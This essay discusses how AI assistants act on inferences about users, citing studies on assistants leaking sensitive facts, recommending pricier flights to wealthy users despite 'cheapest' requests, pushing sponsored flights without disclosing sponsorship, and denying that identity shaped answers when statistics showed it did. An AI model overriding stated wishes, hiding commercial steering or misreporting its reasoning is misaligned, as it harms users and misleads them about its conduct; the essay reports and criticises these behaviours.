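*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. Each of its 950 cases combines an invented user's stored memories, three records that point to one sensitive fact, and a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. The sensitive facts include health conditions, religion and money problems. The assistant drafts a reply, and a second model guesses private facts about the sender from that reply alone.

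The researchers counted leaks only where the task could be completed without using the sensitive records. To allow for lucky guesses, they repeated each case with those records removed and subtracted the second rate from the first:

Leakage = P(correct guess, with the records) − P(same guess, without them)

The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that included an instruction not to overshare. "Stated" means the reply named the sensitive fact, and "guessed" is the leakage score for the second model's first guess.

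| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the fact, but they still left clues. The prompt made their replies only slightly less useful, lowering the share that met every necessary requirement by at most 2.3 percentage points. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce leaks. With the privacy prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked in 24.8% of cases at low reasoning effort and 23.9% at high effort. Removing the name of the condition from its memory also made almost no difference, because a record of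 insulin purchases is enough to prompt a request for a refrigerator.

These figures describe a bad case. The assistant wrote five replies to each message, and even one revealing reply counted as a leak, so a single reply would leak less often. The second model also had instructions to look for private facts, whereas a busy coordinator might not think about the refrigerator.

The test's definition of a necessary requirement is a harder problem, because Huang and colleagues counted only constraints that the user's memory states explicitly. A user who buys insulin may need a refrigerator, and tests of recorded constraints reward an assistant for working this out. The researchers' solution is for the assistant to ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. That works for diabetes, but a request for a kosher meal suggests the user's religion however the assistant words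 it.

### Overriding a stated wish

Priyanshu and colleagues also had their invented users ask for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but an agent that followed the request would have recommended the same flights to both groups. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

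Someone might defend the dearer flight on the grounds that a wealthy traveller would be happier with it. The argument has three steps:

1. People state their needs imperfectly.
2. An assistant can sometimes infer those needs better than people state them.
3. The assistant should therefore act on its inference, even against the stated wish.

People often overlook objectives that matter to them. In Bond's study, for example, business students thought of fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant.

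Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical case for the second step. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. A robot can obey each order, or it can estimate the person's preferences from all the orders so far and choose whatever fits them best. The advantage of the second approach is

Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(ordered choice)]

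where *R* is the value to the person. For the best possible robot, Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative. Such a robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person might care about. Suppose an assistant considers only price and distance, and a user asks for a hotel that is more expensive and farther away than another because it has no stairs. No weighting of price and distance makes that hotel the best choice, so the assistant wrongly concludes that the user has made a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a relevant feature can do worse than one that simply obeys. Adding irrelevant features makes a robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that always obeys. The researchers recommend erring towards obedience while models of people remain imperfect.

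An assistant can also read too much into what someone does. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare people who simply pursue a goal with people who choose their actions to teach a robot what the goal is. A robot has to assume one or the other. If *U* is the value the two achieve together,

U(teaching person, plain reading) ≥ U(plain person, plain reading) ≥ U(plain person, teaching reading)

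A plain reader does at least as well with a teacher as with a plain person, because a teacher communicates in a way that improves the plain reader's results. With a plain person, the plain reading is the best response, so a reader who assumes the person is teaching can do no better. Mistaking a teacher for a plain person is therefore never worse than the reverse. By analogy, an assistant that treats every word as a deliberate signal might conclude that a user who doesn't mention price doesn't care about it.

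Some economists doubt that there is always a better preference to infer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, arguing that these attempts imagine a rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends such reconstruction without assuming an inner agent, by appealing to structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together. This defence works best when a user's request contradicts firm aims they already have. An assistant can reconstruct little for a first-time hiker who has no view on lug depth.

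### From a good inference to a decision

Even if the first two steps are true, the third doesn't follow, because correctly inferring what would make someone happier doesn't settle who should decide. The wealthy traveller may be saving for something, or may just dislike paying for legroom. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, argues that AI could save consumers money and protect their health by correcting for poor information and bias, but also insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, because people care about different things. The assistant therefore has a good reason to mention the better seat, but not to book it.

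The user's right to choose is weaker when somebody else bears the consequences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice for people caring for animals, children and older adults. The advice depended heavily on the user's preferences, even clinically inferior ones. In matched eldercare cases, an inferior preference had a similar effect on the advice whether it came from the patient or a caregiver. In this study, the models deferred too readily to users rather than overriding them.

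Wrong inferences are also hard to detect. A user who never sees the cheaper flight may accept the dearer one, and the assistant may then save the purchase as evidence that they like comfort. The assistant would need to be very confident to justify the risk. Suppose the dearer flight leaves a user $40 better off if the inference is right and $200 worse off if it is wrong. If *q* is the chance that it is right, overriding the request helps on average only when

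40q > 200(1 − q)

which means that *q* must exceed about 83%. Recommending the cheapest flight and mentioning the other in a sentence captures most of the benefit at almost no risk.

An assistant's inference about what a user wants deserves even less trust when the recommender profits from it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The models' instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsored airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 28% of the time. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time when the request suggested a well-off user and 48.6% when it suggested a poorer one.

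In a second experiment, users asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. In the first experiment, telling models to serve only the customer made many of them recommend fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini usually recommended more.

If an assistant steers customers towards options that earn the company more, the company could describe this as insight into what they really want, and its sales figures wouldn't show otherwise. *TourMart* (2026) points out that a booking looks the same in a platform's tests whether the assistant found a better match or steered the traveller towards a higher commission.

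### The case against taking people literally

Defenders of inference reasonably reply that literal compliance also imposes a reading nobody chose. A user who asks for the cheapest flight to a meeting in Chicago hasn't chosen to miss the meeting, so an assistant that books a flight landing after it ends has made that decision for them. Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, makes the broader point that nobody can avoid influencing choices, because every choice is made in some setting. An assistant that lists flights, for example, has to put one of them first, and that order can affect which one the user picks.

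An assistant can't avoid interpreting requests, but some interpretations are more justified than others. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, excluding flights that arrive too late fills a gap in the request, and the cheapest remaining flight is still what the user asked for. Recommending business class contradicts the request. Users can also anticipate a fairly literal reading, because they know what they typed, but not one based on an email about their pension. Both Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec call for a middle ground between reading requests too literally and assuming too much.

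### Making assumptions easy to correct

The simplest remedy is to state the assumption, as in "I left out hotels with stairs." This works well against needless caution, if the user reads it. It works less well for guesses about identity. In Kantharuban's study, the models' responses often included a denial that identity had influenced them, although the statistics showed that it had. An assistant can report what it did to the list more reliably than it can report why. For example, it can note that a cheaper flight exists and give the price, which the user can check.

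Users also need a way to correct the assumption. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) suggests showing people the profile behind their recommendations and letting them change it. However, a correction doesn't always last. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their gender and then mentioned hobbies or foods stereotypically linked to another gender. All three small open models they tested sometimes went back to the stereotype. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics occasionally increased stereotyping.

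Specific instructions seem to work better. In Priyanshu's tests, setting a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap between rich and poor for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user prompt of about 30 tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models it tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. But users have to know they need such a prompt.

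Limiting the agent's access helps only if the right data is blocked. Blocking financial information nearly closed the gap in flight prices, but blocking employment information widened GPT-5.5's gap in insurance prices by 40%, perhaps because the agent relied more on the financial records it could still read.

The third remedy is to act on an assumption only where the user can undo the result. A user can reject a suggested flight or cancel a refundable booking, but can't make a travel coordinator forget about their diabetes. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending a message that reveals personal information. Asking for approval every time would also be a problem, because people often don't want to choose, and forcing them to do so overrides that wish (Sunstein, 2017, *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*). An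 assistant could reasonably assume that the user wants a morning flight, book a refundable ticket and tell them it has done so, but it should ask before telling the hotel about their insulin.
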